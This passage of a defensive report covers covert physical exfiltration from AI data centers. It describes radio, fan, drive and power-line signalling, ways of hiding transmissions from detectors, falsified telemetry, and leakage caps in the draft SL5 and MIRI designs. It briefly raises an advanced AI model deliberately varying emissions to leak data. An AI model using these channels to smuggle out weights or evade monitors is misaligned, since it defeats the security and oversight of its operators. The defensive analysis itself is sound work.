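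Defenders can improve the odds by scanning a narrower range. A receiver that covers only 6 GHz at the same speed returns to each frequency every 15 milliseconds, which raises the chance of catching one burst to 8 percent and of catching at least one in 100 to more than 99.9 percent. An attacker can respond by transmitting above 6 GHz, though walls and racks generally block higher frequencies more. Defenders can also stagger the scans of several receivers. Eight receivers would have about a 10 percent chance of catching a single burst anywhere in the full 40 GHz range, if all were close enough to pick it up. Continuous coverage of that range would take 400 receivers of this kind at every listening position, and Nguyen and colleagues consider constant coverage of every frequency impractical.

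### How a transmission hides

An attacker can also make a signal hard to recognize, even when the monitoring receiver is tuned to the right frequency at the right time. Direct-sequence spread spectrum combines each bit with a fast code that spreads its energy over a wide band, and the intended receiver uses the same code to recombine that energy. *Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems (SCISRS)* (Kolb, 2020) gives GPS as an everyday example. Phones routinely use GPS signals even though they arrive at between −130 and −122 dBm, which is 11 to 19 dB below the receiver's noise floor of about −111 dBm.

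An energy detector can find such a signal only by adding up power for a long time. A cyclostationary detector looks for repetition instead. Betz (2003), in *Feature Detection*, explains that most radio transmissions contain regular rates, such as the rate at which the transmitter switches from one symbol to the next. This regularity makes parts of the signal at different frequencies rise and fall together, which random noise does not do. The detector multiplies the received components at pairs of frequencies a fixed distance apart, averages the result over time and looks for pairs that stay correlated, so it can find a signal that adds almost nothing to the total power. The defender doesn't know the spacing in advance, however, and Bell and colleagues note that searching for it takes a great deal of computing.

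A frequency-hopping transmitter jumps between channels in an order shared only with its intended receiver. This does little to prevent interception. If a transmitter sends continuously and hops 1,000 times a second, the monitoring receiver in the example above will overlap with about 12 hops every second. Each hop may be strong enough for a simple energy detector to pick up, but the hops look like unrelated specks at different frequencies. The software has to use their shape, timing or location to recognize that they come from one transmitter.

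An attacker can also place a weak signal right beside a strong one, a technique that Kolb calls snuggling. Searchlight's designers tested it with weak signals 0.5 to 2 MHz from stronger ones. Even when both signals were strong, Searchlight could not separate transmissions less than 0.8 MHz apart and tended to draw one rectangle around both. A finer spectrum estimate helps, and so does a baseline that includes the exact shape of the legitimate signal.

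Mimicry is even harder to detect, because the signal is sent openly and looks legitimate. Kolb's examples include imitations of a cell tower and a neighbor's Wi-Fi. An attacker can also alter a real transmission slightly, so that ordinary equipment still decodes it while an accomplice reads the extra information. An energy detector will pick up both kinds of signal but won't flag either as suspicious. Researchers at Virginia Tech used machine learning to identify the individual radio that sent a signal, even when several radios of the same model were transmitting the same message. Location can also expose an imitation, since a neighbor's router should not be transmitting from inside a server rack.

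| Disguise | Energy detector | Cyclostationary detector | Learned detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short burst | Good if the receiver is tuned to it and it is strong enough | Often too little signal to reveal a pattern | Useful for sorting bursts after detection |
| Spread spectrum | Weak, needs long averaging | Best suited, but costly when the code rate is unknown | Helps recognize the pattern |
| Frequency hopping | Finds single hops | Useful when hops are long enough | Can link hops to one transmitter |
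| Signal beside a strong one | Tends to merge the two | Can separate them if their rates differ | Can learn the strong signal's normal shape |
| Mimicry or alteration | Finds it but sees nothing wrong | May reveal an unusual rate | Best suited, if trained on the legitimate radios |

Bell and colleagues chose not to rely on learned detectors for detection, although they look attractive in this table. An anomaly is by definition something the defender didn't expect, so training examples are hard to supply. Networks that do well on simulated signals also tend to do worse on real ones.

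### The SCISRS program

The largest public attempt to solve these problems together came from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Its program, Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems (SCISRS), began in October 2021. ODNI's *IARPA Announces Launch of SCISRS Program* (2021) names five contractors: AiRANACULUS, BAE Systems, Expedition Technology, JASR Systems and Northrop Grumman. BAE Systems (2022) valued its contract at $14 million.

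The plan for IARPA's SCISRS program had three phases over 42 months. Contractors began with hidden signals, including spread-spectrum, hopping, burst and snuggling transmissions, then moved on to altered and mimicked signals, and finally to abnormal emanations from electronic equipment. According to Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks proposals for SCISRS program*, the methods had to work with a different hardware design in each phase, so contractors could not succeed by tuning their software to one receiver.

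The contractors' software ran at two test beds, one in the Pacific Northwest and one in the mid-Atlantic. Both contained a working network and the equipment of a secure office, with airports, radio stations and other offices nearby. Kolb, who managed the program, specified spaces of 1,000 to 5,000 square feet with more than 40 cataloged radio sources. Testers then secretly added anomalous signals and sometimes unannounced hardware. The hypothetical 30,000-square-foot hall described earlier would be at least six times as large as the spaces Kolb specified.

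Kolb's targets show what the government thought was possible. The first percentage in each cell is the share of signals that contractors should detect, and the second is the false positive rate.

| Type of signal | Hidden-signal phase | Mimicry phase | Emanations phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communications | 90%, 5% | 94%, 2% | 98%, 1% |
| Hidden signals | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% |
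| Altered or mimicked signals | None | 50%, 10% | 50%, 10% |
| Abnormal emanations | 80%, 10% | 80%, 10% | 50%, 10% |

For hidden and mimicked signals that contractors had encountered in an earlier phase, the target rose to 80 percent. The 50 percent figures partly reflect the design of the tests, which ran from easy to hard and were meant to produce success about half the time. They are still modest for a program that took intelligence agencies' best ideas and put five specialist teams to work on them. The target for emanations fell in the last phase because testers might use software to generate the abnormal signals, the case that most resembles malware making a server transmit.

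IARPA has not published detection rates from the test beds, so outsiders cannot tell whether any team met these targets. IARPA's program page, *Securing Compartmented Information with Smart Radio Systems*, refers readers to Google Scholar for publications. At the program's start, Kolb warned in IARPA's *Cutting Off Bad Actors' Access to Data* (2021) that success was not guaranteed.

Searchlight offers the best public evidence, since SCISRS paid for part of the work and some of Searchlight's developers worked at JASR Systems. The researchers built a difficult scene of more than 200 signals, including snugglers and spread-spectrum transmissions, and sent it between real radios. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB, Searchlight found 54 percent of the signals, with a false alarm rate of 12.8 percent. At −4 dB it found 36 percent, with a false alarm rate of 1.7 percent, and at −8 dB it found only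 4 percent. It found 64 percent of simulated signals at −4 dB, so using real radios reduced detections by almost half.

These scores understate Searchlight's ability to detect that something is present. Many misses at high signal strength occurred because it drew one rectangle around several signals and received credit for only one. Bell and colleagues estimate that without such failures it would have found at least 95 percent of the simulated signals. For security, though, merging a covert signal with its legitimate neighbor is a serious failure, because the guard sees only the neighbor. The test also measured only detection, and Searchlight does not identify which signals are suspicious.

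In December 2024, Virginia Tech, which worked with Northrop Grumman, wrote that its team was one of only two left in the final phase. IARPA's page lists three contractors, Northrop Grumman, Expedition Technology and JASR Systems. Intelligence Community News' *Expedition Technology earns Phase 3 IARPA SCISRS contract* reports that Expedition received $4.8 million for 12 months of work in the final phase. AiRANACULUS is no longer on IARPA's list, but it won a public contest in analyzing crowded radio scenes in January 2025, according to Genesys Lab's *Dataset for the First Radio-Frequency Spectrum-Sharing Challenge (RFSSC)*.

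The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), which ran one of the SCISRS test beds, is developing a new in-place monitoring system for government facilities that combines sensitive receivers with machine learning. PNNL does not link the system to SCISRS or give any test results.

### Carriers beamed in from outside

Defenders have a reason to monitor incoming radio signals as well as the outgoing ones they usually look for. In *Injected and Leaked*, presented at USENIX Security, Yan, Shao and colleagues (2026) beamed a steady radio signal at ordinary devices and recovered information from what came back. The Soviets had done something similar with the Great Seal bug, but they had to plant a specially built resonator, while Yan and colleagues used components already inside headphones, desk phones, fans and lamps.

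The physics is the same as in a nonlinear junction detector. Amplifiers, power converters and similar parts respond partly to the square of the voltage across them. If that voltage is the sum of a secret signal S and an injected carrier C, its square is

(S + C)² = S² + C² + 2SC

The last term is the carrier multiplied by the secret, so the secret appears as small variations on a radio wave. The original signal, such as sound or a fan's motor current, has too low a frequency for the device to radiate it well by itself. When the researchers tested four kinds of component without the injected carrier, they detected no leakage between 0 and 2 GHz, so a conventional TEMPEST test of those components would have found nothing.

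The team tested 11 commercial devices. At a transmitter power of 18 dBm (about 63 milliwatts), it could detect leakage from most of them at 3 to 6 meters. With a $415 amplifier that raised the power to 40 dBm (10 watts), it recovered intelligible speech from headphones 30 meters away. It also eavesdropped on a headset through a 30-centimeter concrete wall. Microphones carry much weaker signals than headphones, and the attack worked on them only within about 30 centimeters.

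Yan and colleagues used the attack to infer the speed of household fans and the power drawn by lamps, but they did not test it on servers. Servers also have fans and power converters, though picking out one machine among thousands of identical ones would be much harder than picking out a lamp on a desk. The attack recovered slow analog signals, and the paper leaves the digital signals inside computers to future work, so the results do not show that anyone could extract a key or model weights this way.

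A defender can find the injected carrier far more easily than the leak. In open space, a 10-watt transmission at 1 GHz would measure about −22 dBm after 30 meters, even without a directional antenna, which is more than 100 dB above the thermal noise in a 4-kilohertz channel. The carrier is also continuous for as long as the attacker listens, so a scanning receiver would cross it ten times a second. The leaked information is a faint signal right beside a very strong one, which is the hardest case for detectors. Yan and colleagues list monitoring for anomalous carriers among the promising defenses, since an attacker can overcome partial shielding or filtering by using more power.

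Existing procedures could easily overlook such a carrier. It would be stronger outdoors than indoors, and sweep technicians usually take such signals for broadcasts. A ban on wireless devices in the hall would not stop it, because the transmitter is outside the fence. The monitoring system needs receivers at the perimeter as well as in the hall, and a baseline that lists every strong outside transmitter by frequency and direction. Security staff could then investigate a new steady carrier pointed at the building even if nothing inside appeared to be transmitting.

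## The case for watching the machines themselves

Malware that turns a server into a transmitter has to change how the server behaves. It must vary a fan's speed to signal by sound, or start and stop work on the processor to signal through the power cable, before any microphone or current sensor can detect the signal. Supporters of monitoring telemetry therefore argue that such malware is cheapest to detect at the server itself, which already measures most of these quantities to prevent overheating.

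Defenders who use telemetry also don't need to guess how the attacker will listen. A change in fan speed looks the same in the server's records whether the attacker's receiver is a phone, a laptop or a sensor taped to the rack. A training cluster contains thousands of servers of the same model doing similar work, so defenders can compare them with one another, much as the technicians of Project GUNMAN compared typewriters with a clean one. Telemetry can't detect an implant that runs on its own battery and doesn't affect its host.

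### Three laboratory experiments

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel ran the best-known experiments on these channels, and their results show what a detector would have to pick up. In *Fansmitter*, a Dell desktop transmitted to a Samsung phone in a computer lab with seven workstations and the air conditioning on. The malware switched a fan between two speeds 250 to 600 revolutions per minute apart. The phone received up to 15 bits per minute at one meter and 10 bits per minute at up to eight meters. At the higher rate, sending a 256-bit encryption key takes 17 minutes, and each bit lasts about four seconds. One wire in a standard fan connector continuously reports the fan's speed to the motherboard, so the server measures the same change that the phone has to detect from sound.

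The researchers were pessimistic about countermeasures. They warned that malware can hide from monitoring software by using rootkit techniques, which conceal malicious code deep in a system, and that noise detectors give false alarms. They recognized that water cooling could prevent the sound but thought it impractical for wide use, though they were writing in 2016, before liquid cooling became common in AI servers.

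Guri, Solewicz and colleagues (2016), in *DiskFiltration*, sent data using the noise of the arm that moves across a hard drive's disks. They tested five desktop computers and an external drive, again with a phone as the receiver, and reported 180 bits per minute and a range of up to two meters. They may not have reached that speed at that range, because the top rate required 0.3-second bits, which worked in quiet places, while the recording shown for two meters used bits of one and two seconds. Ordinary programs made only short bursts of this noise, because they mostly read data in sequence and the computer keeps recently used data in memory, so minutes of regular arm movement would be unusual.

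Solid-state drives have no moving arm, so the researchers concluded that switching to them would remove the threat. They were less hopeful about detection, because malware in the core of the operating system can evade software that looks for suspicious drive activity, legitimate activity can look much like the malware's, and noise detectors generally need a quiet room.

Power draw is a much faster channel. In *PowerHammer*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2018) varied the load on a computer's processor and measured the result with a current sensor clamped around the power cable. Without errors, a desktop computer sent 1,000 bits per second and an IBM server sent 100, which is enough to send a 256-bit key in under three seconds. At the main electrical panel, where other equipment shared the line, the desktop's rate fell to 10 bits per second, with about 4 percent of the bits wrong. Noise from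 that equipment mattered more than the length of the wiring, since such signals lose only about 10 dB per kilometer of indoor cable.

The researchers proposed monitoring the power lines with the same kind of clamp, but warned that finding a covert signal in a noisy spectrum might not be reliable. They expected detection software on the computer to give many false alarms, because plenty of legitimate programs also work the processor hard. Their malware needed no special privileges and consisted mostly of ordinary calculations.

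All three are small laboratory demonstrations from before 2025. None took place in a data hall or used an AI accelerator. Later work has added new components and receivers. *SmartAttack* (2025) uses a smartwatch to receive ultrasonic signals. In *SPECTER*, Choi, Jung and Yoon (2026) signaled by switching the power state of USB devices. They sent 0.2 to 0.25 bits per second through a charging phone and 1 bit per second through a mouse. At those rates, sending a 256-bit key takes between 4 and 21 minutes.

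The USB channel is an unusually strong argument for telemetry. It puts no secret data into USB transfers, so software that inspects them won't find any, but the switching can trigger notifications on the computer and interrupt the device. The malware also needs administrator privileges. Choi and colleagues recommend that defenders treat USB power and device-state events as security telemetry. The operating system can already produce these records, but defenders would have to collect them.

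### What a server can report, and how often

A channel shows up in telemetry only if the server takes readings often enough. *pAElla* (Libri, Bartolini and Benini, 2020), a study of malware detection in data centers, gives the shortest intervals between readings for several common sources. The table adds typical intervals for the other sources, though these vary by product.

| Source | What it measures | Interval between readings |
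|---|---|---|
| Baseboard management controller | Fan speed, temperature, server power | About 1 second |
| Intel's built-in energy counters | Processor and memory power | 1 millisecond at best |
| IBM's Amester tool | Server power | 250 microseconds at best |
| Accelerator's own software | Accelerator power and temperature | Often tens of milliseconds or more |
| Operating system's drive counters | Number of reads and writes, time spent busy | Often 1 second or more |
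| Rack power meter | Total power of all servers in the rack | Seconds to minutes |
| Separate sensor used by Libri and colleagues | Power entering one server's electronics | 20 microseconds |

A sensor needs more than two readings per cycle to follow a regular variation, so one reading per second cannot track variations faster than half a cycle per second. Faster variations can appear as slower ones. For example, if a fan's speed rises and falls once every 1.1 seconds, readings taken once a second will show a false cycle of 11 seconds. If the sensor instead averages its measurements over each second, the variation mostly cancels out.

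Standard telemetry is fast enough to follow the fan channel, since a management controller would take about four readings during even the shortest bit. It is too slow to follow the drive channel at its top rate of about three bits per second. But drive counters include every operation between readings, so a long run of unusual activity still raises the total.

Intel's counters and Amester take readings far too slowly to detect the power channel. Guri and colleagues used frequencies between 5 and 24 kilohertz, because noise below 5 kilohertz corrupted more than a quarter of the bits. A detector needs at least 10,000 readings per second to pick up the bottom of that range and 48,000 to cover all of it. Intel's counters provide 1,000 readings per second and Amester 4,000. Both might show a rise in average power, but the average would not reveal a message. The separate sensor takes 50,000 readings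 per second, which is just enough to cover the range.

Readings taken that fast are hard to collect centrally. Libri and colleagues calculate that a supercomputer with 41,000 servers would generate about 20.5 gigabytes of measurements per second. They put a small, cheap computer beside each server to analyze its readings and send only alarms over the network.

Metering a whole rack costs less than metering each server, but it makes any one server's signal harder to pick out. When the attacker's clamp moved from the desktop's own cable to a shared panel, the channel slowed by a factor of 100, and a defender who measures a whole rack faces the same problem. A defender who wants to see what one server is doing has to put the meter on that server's supply.

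### From a reading to a suspect process

Fans speed up whenever a server gets hot, so a detector cannot raise an alarm at every change. It first has to predict what the fan should be doing. A simple model for a single fan is

R̂ = a + bT + cP

where R̂ is the predicted speed, T is the temperature, P is the power the server is drawing, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to records from a period when the server was healthy. The detector subtracts the prediction from the reported speed. What is left over, called the residual, should be small and irregular.

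Suppose that the residuals of a healthy fan typically vary by 200 rpm, and that malware switches the fan between two speeds 250 rpm apart, the smallest swing in the fan experiment. Each reading then shifts by only 125 rpm up or down, too little to make any single reading look suspicious. But the variance of the residuals, which is the average of their squares, rises 39 percent, from 40,000 to 55,625. The controller takes 1,024 readings in the 17 minutes needed to send a key, and over that many readings chance would typically shift the measured variance by about 4.4 percent. The increase is almost nine times that size, so a detector could find it without knowing when each bit began.

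That calculation assumes errors are independent from one second to the next. Real fans change speed gradually, so neighboring readings resemble each other and each adds less information. An attacker can also use a smaller swing. With a swing of 50 rpm, the variance rises by only 1.6 percent, and the detector would need about 20 hours of continuous signaling before that rise reached three times the typical chance variation. A smaller swing is also harder for the attacker's microphone to pick up, which makes the channel slower or shorter-range.

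If the variance looks odd, the detector can test for the structure of a message. A signal built from two fan speeds makes the residuals cluster around two values instead of one. Bits of equal length produce a pattern that lines up with itself when shifted by a whole number of bits. Many experimental channels also begin each block of data with the same short sequence so the receiver can synchronize. In the fan experiment, this sequence took up four of every 16 bits, which gives a detector a regularly repeating pattern to find. An attacker who arranged the timing with the receiver in advance could leave the sequence out.

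Comparing a server with its neighbors helps rule out innocent causes. If warm air enters a row, the fans in many servers will speed up together. If one fan alternates between two speeds while others in the same server hold steady, the cause is more likely a failing part or a deliberate command.

The last step is to find the process responsible. This can be simple for fans, because the motherboard normally sets their speed automatically. The malware in the fan experiment had to override that control, so any unexplained switch to manual control is reason enough for an alert. For drives, investigators can examine the activity of each running program. *SATAn* (Guri, 2022), a study of radio signals from drive cables, plotted the transmitting program's drive operations per second and the share of time it kept the drive busy. The program stood out clearly from a web browser, but that was the only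 ordinary program in the comparison, and Guri warns that separating malicious from legitimate activity on a running system is very difficult. Replacing hard drives with solid-state drives removes the sound but does not prevent this kind of radio signaling, since Guri's test computers had solid-state drives.

Power is the hardest case because the malware transmits by changing the processor load. If the model predicts power from load, a covert signal changes both together, and the difference between predicted and measured power stays close to zero. The detector therefore has to predict the load itself from the job that the server is supposed to be running. This could work on a cluster that repeats the same training step for weeks, although normal training has large power swings of its own. A facility could also smooth changes in fan speed or power with firmware instead of trying to detect the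 signals.

### Detectors with measured accuracy

Libri and colleagues built the closest thing to a tested data center detector. Their sensor sits inside the server, between the power supply and the circuits that feed the processor and other components. A small computer beside it collects about 0.16 seconds of readings at a time and calculates how much of the variation in power occurs at each frequency. When the researchers ran a test program that switched the processor between heavy work and idling 1,000 times per second, a clear peak appeared at 1 kilohertz, along with its harmonics.

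A neural network called an autoencoder, trained only on healthy data, then compresses each of these spectra and tries to reconstruct it. Unfamiliar patterns produce larger reconstruction errors, and the system raises an alarm if the error is too high in more than 30 percent of a job's spectra. Each application has its own model, and a central system identifies the application running on the server. The detector can therefore compare power with the assigned job, as the power channel requires.

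The researchers tested it with 95 samples of ordinary malware running in the background of six scientific programs and an idle system. It scored 0.998 on F1, which combines missed detections and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1. The best competing method, which used processor statistics and power summaries every 20 milliseconds, scored 0.758. The same type of neural network scored 0.627 on that slower data, so the faster measurements account for much of the improvement.

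These results are strong, but the tests were narrow. The detector missed about three of 665 infected runs, all of them while the system was idle. It raised no false alarms, but the test included only 42 healthy runs, too few to rule out a false alarm rate of several percent. All the tests took place on one isolated server without accelerators, although a production supercomputer already uses the same type of sensor.

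The malware was also not designed to send a covert signal. The sensor is fast enough to pick up the frequencies used in the power-line experiments, but a brief transmission could easily go undetected under the 30 percent rule. A key that takes three seconds to send would affect less than 0.1 percent of an hour-long job. A detector for covert channels would need to examine short periods separately, which would give it many more chances to raise a false alarm.

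Researchers have also built detectors for thermal covert channels inside a single processor, where one core heats up in a pattern and another reads the temperature. *MeMoir* (2024) cites two from 2023, including one designed for signals the attacker has deliberately obscured. Detection is much easier in this setting than in a data hall because the sender and receiver share a chip and the detector can use temperature sensors right beside them.

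Experiments on individual PCs are consistent with the data center study. *Malware Detection on General-Purpose Computers Using Power Consumption Monitoring* (2017) measured four supply lines inside a computer before and after infection with two rootkits. With one rootkit, idle power increased in every comparison, but power while opening a web browser increased in only a third. With the other, power increased in two-thirds of comparisons in both conditions. A rootkit can hide from the operating system and still use electricity, but its effect on power readings depends on what else the computer is doing. *Towards Malware Detection via CPU Power Consumption* (2018) used external power monitoring and warned that when infections are rare, even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms.

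Nobody appears to have published a detector with measured accuracy against fan, drive or power channels in a working data center. The parts exist, including fast sensors, models of normal behavior and tests for regular patterns, but how well they would work together across thousands of AI servers is unknown.

### When the attacker controls the reports

The main objection to telemetry is that an attacker who controls a server may also control what it reports. Malware could make a fan alternate between two speeds while reporting a steady speed to the monitoring system.

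The risk that malware will falsify a machine's own measurements depends on the attacker's privileges. The malware in the power-line experiments ran as an ordinary program, which normally cannot alter those measurements. Fan control usually requires a special driver, and the USB channel requires administrator privileges. Malware with that much access can probably falsify any readings that pass through the operating system.

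The usual way to avoid relying on the operating system is to take readings from the baseboard management controller, but attackers can target that controller too. In July 2026, researchers at the security company Lava reported finding 36,872 management controllers reachable over the public internet (Help Net Security, *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login*, 2026). Of these, 24,650 would give a stranger a scrambled form of a password before login. The researchers estimated they could recover about a third of the passwords using public word lists or predictable factory formats.

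The flaw has been public since 2013 and comes from the design of a management protocol. Moore's *Lights Out* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate scan, in which 24,129 of 40,634 responding devices gave out the scrambled password. He notes that the protocol's specification requires this behavior, so owners cannot simply switch it off.

These numbers show how often owners neglect their controllers, but not that frontier AI companies leave theirs exposed. A carefully run facility would keep them on a separate network. Supermicro, whose servers are common in AI computing, made most of the controllers in Lava's data. With permission, the researchers tested two at an American company that rents out servers with accelerators, and could recover the factory passwords still in use on both. The company closed the exposure. Supermicro told Lava that it already advises customers to change factory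 passwords and would consider stronger ones for future hardware.

An attacker who takes over a controller is well placed to hide. *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management* (Plumb, 2026) quotes Lava's head of security research, who explains that most security tools watch the operating system and its programs, while the controller works underneath them. Compromised controllers have also given false reports before. The iLOBleed rootkit, documented in 2021, lived in the management controllers of HPE servers. Moore writes that when an administrator tried to upgrade the controller's firmware, the rootkit faked the upgrade and stayed in place.

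### Sensors that the server cannot alter

Defenders can respond by adding instruments that the server cannot alter. A power sensor with its own computer and network connection can reveal a pattern of power use that the server does not report. The clamp used in the power-line experiments was an inexpensive hobbyist part plugged into a laptop's audio input. Its low price helps attackers, but it also means that defenders could afford to fit similar sensors to many servers.

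A microphone can check a fan. The main tone of a fan has a frequency of

f = nR / 60

where n is the number of blades and R is the speed in rpm. A seven-blade fan at 4,000 rpm produces a tone of about 467 hertz, and at 4,250 rpm the tone rises to 496 hertz. If the controller reports a steady 4,000 rpm while the tone moves back and forth between those frequencies, either the report is false or the microphone is hearing a different fan.

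In a hall with thousands of similar fans, the second explanation is a serious problem. The microphone would have to be very close to the server, probably inside its case. A vibration sensor fixed to the case should pick up less airborne noise, although other servers shake the same rack. There is little published evidence for either method in data centers, and the warnings about false alarms from noise detectors came from much quieter rooms.

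Cooling offers another check, because the air or liquid passing through a server must carry away its heat. An air-cooled server that draws 10 kilowatts and warms the air by 15°C needs about 0.55 cubic meters of air per second. Airflow is roughly proportional to fan speed, so if all the fans run 6 percent faster at the same power, the temperature rise should fall by almost 1°C. A separate power meter and thermometers at the front and back of the server can reveal a falsely reported fan speed. The check works only if a change lasts long enough for the metal parts to warm or cool, and a change in one small fan may have too little effect to measure.

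To check power against the assigned job, the defender also needs a trustworthy account of the work being done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) concludes that very slow covert channels inherently favor the attacker, and that trying to stop every single bit from escaping is probably futile. It suggests separate checks on how a cluster uses its computing capacity, such as tapping the network between servers and accounting for the data that pass through. The defender could also use those measurements to model expected power. An attacker would then have to falsify the job record, the network traffic and the server's telemetry consistently, while the external meter still showed the true power draw.

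Independent sensors also create a risk, because every channel in this section needs a receiver near the server. An attacker who takes control of the defender's microphone or fast current sensor could use it as that receiver. The sensors therefore need a separate network that carries only brief alarms, as in the design by Libri and colleagues, and no raw recordings. A sweep team also has to inspect the sensors and list them in the baseline, because a malicious sensor would look just like a legitimate one.

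## The case for limiting leakage instead of detecting it

Sweeps, radio monitoring and telemetry must detect a leak before anyone can stop it. Supporters of the fourth view would spend first on physical limits to how much data can leave, and use detection as a backup. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) gives the basic argument that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. This holds only if the limit covers sound, radio and power cables as well as the network.

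The evidence for this view consists of recent designs and laboratory measurements of individual channels. Nobody appears to have published a field trial.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard is the most detailed of these designs. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force includes about 50 people from AI laboratories, government, data center operators and chip companies. They want US laboratories to be able to reach SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026, and a copy updated on June 4 has the same version number.

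The draft puts the most sensitive models in "weight enclaves", air-gapped networks that each occupy a single site. An enclave can send data to the laboratory's wider secure network only through hardware that caps the transfer rate. The wider network has no outside connections. The draft also calls for monitoring of traffic and hidden messages, but relies on the cap to keep limiting leakage if all the monitoring fails.

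A cap is practical only if the model is much larger than the output its users need. The draft does not set the limit, but by a rough calculation, a terabyte of weights would take a year to leak at a cap of about 250 kilobits per second. An uncompressed token (a word or piece of a word) takes about 17 bits, so that cap allows about 15,000 tokens per second, enough for 300 simultaneous conversations at 50 tokens per second each. That might suit a research group, but not a public chatbot.

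Compression helps because text shrinks more easily than weights do. Rinberg and colleagues used language models to compress chatbot conversations to about a tenth of their original size, which would raise the 300 conversations to 3,000. They also tested a much tighter limit, in which a strong model gives only ten yes-or-no answers to a weaker model that writes the reply. On harder tests, this let the weaker model solve 7 to 38 percent of the problems that previously only the strong model could solve. But the weaker model did about as well when it answered its own questions, so the strong model's answers added little.

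The draft also suggests that operators can save bandwidth by stripping a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by having it send only a high-level plan for an experiment to a less capable model outside the enclave, which carries it out. Anything too large for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical media.

The draft requires shielded racks to limit leakage through channels other than the network. The racks must weaken radio signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 dB, a factor of 10 billion. The draft requires this because states can extract information from a machine's emissions, and because an advanced AI model might learn to vary those emissions deliberately. It bans wireless devices as well as cameras and microphones used for conferencing, so an operator who wanted microphones to check fan speeds would probably need to justify an exception. Inspectors would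 examine critical hardware before its first use and periodically afterward, using X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.

The draft does not require sweeps. Its 43 controls come from ten families in NIST's catalog of security controls, and none come from Risk Assessment, the family that contains the control for TSCM surveys. This omission is weak evidence that the task force thinks sweeps are unnecessary, because the draft is partial. It covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, while a laboratory could hire a sweep team much later. Thiergart and colleagues also write that SL5 will need many other controls, including most of those in existing high-security baselines.

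RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a more restrictive design for buildings that only run finished models. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 out of reach, but it now thinks proven technology is enough to build such a center. Because the center would have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, RAND recommends it mainly for national security and emergency response. RAND also calls for detailed design and prototypes first. A training hall where researchers change the code every day would be harder to protect this way.

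### Tolerating a few kilobits per second

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, published *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a design for a different scenario, in which countries have agreed to limit AI development. The owner of a data center lets inspectors install network taps, which intercept traffic on the cables, to check that nobody is training or running an undeclared model. The taps are of little use if the owner can send data by other routes, so the essay looks for ways to restrict all of those routes.

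Some of those routes are far faster than the fan, drive and power channels described earlier, the fastest of which carried 1,000 bits per second. MIRI cites laboratory work in which purpose-built devices sent 180 kilobits per second by ultrasound across 6 meters of air, and 17 megabits per second by vibration through about 6 centimeters of steel. *BitJabber* used a computer's ordinary memory, with no added transmitter, to send 100 kilobits per second by radio through a 15-centimeter concrete wall. Sending a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take about 65 days at that rate and about nine hours at the rate achieved through steel.

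The essay would tolerate leakage of a few kilobits per second, which makes the defense much cheaper than trying to stop every bit. When a signal is far weaker than the noise, the Shannon-Hartley formula simplifies to

C ≈ 1.44 × B × SNR

To limit leakage through a 1-gigahertz-wide channel to 1 kilobit per second, the defender has to keep the signal-to-noise ratio below about −62 dB, or below −92 dB for a limit of 1 bit per second. Every tenfold cut in leakage requires another 10 dB of shielding, filtering or jamming.

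MIRI's design puts a sheet-metal enclosure around each group of eight racks, filters the power cables, and breaks the paths that sound and electrical signals could take through pipes and cooling water. Sensors monitor for signals that should not be there, and unannounced inspections look for parts with no legitimate purpose, such as ultrasonic transmitters. These layers reinforce one another because an attacker who uses a stronger transmitter to get through the enclosure makes the signal easier for the sensors to detect and the hardware easier for an inspector to find.

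The two designs call for different levels of shielding. MIRI notes that some existing enclosures achieve 100 dB, but that this is hard to match for an AI rack, which needs openings for air, heavy power cables and many optical fibers. It therefore recommends simpler enclosures and relies on the other layers to compensate for the weaker shielding. The SL5 draft requires 100 dB but lists a lower figure among its open questions.

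MIRI estimates that the parts for each eight-rack unit would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the price of the racks at $4 million each. For the hypothetical hall with 1,000 racks, that comes to $4.4 million to $19 million. The estimate assumes mass production for worldwide use. Power filters are probably the largest expense, and they are hard to price because manufacturers mostly build them by hand to order.

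Guards and inspections would cost extra. Destroying ten racks to look for hidden parts would cost $40 million in hardware alone, more than twice the highest estimate for the cost of parts for the whole hall. The essay also leaves open whether such a teardown would favor the inspector or a skilled attacker. The essay, which rests on three weeks of research, predicts that countries would want to build and attack a prototype before trusting the design. The cost estimate is a reason to build that prototype, but it is too uncertain to use for a budget.

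### Weights and keys

A cap on the leakage rate protects large secrets better than small ones. The 70-billion-parameter model contains 560 billion bits and would take about three and a half years to leak at 5 kilobits per second. A 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, even at 1 bit per second.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 bit per second | Time at 5 kilobits per second |
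|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| One page of text | 24,000 | 7 hours | 5 seconds |
| 10 megabytes of code | 80 million | 2.5 years | 4.4 hours |
| Model with 70 billion parameters | 560 billion | 18,000 years | 3.5 years |
| Model with a trillion parameters | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 51 years |

These times assume that the attacker sends the weights at full size. Brown, Rivera and colleagues shrank a small model to a sixteenth of its usual 16-bit size with little loss of quality (*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, 2026), so operators should base a cap on the compressed size. At that size, about one bit per parameter, sending the 70-billion-parameter model would take a little over five months.

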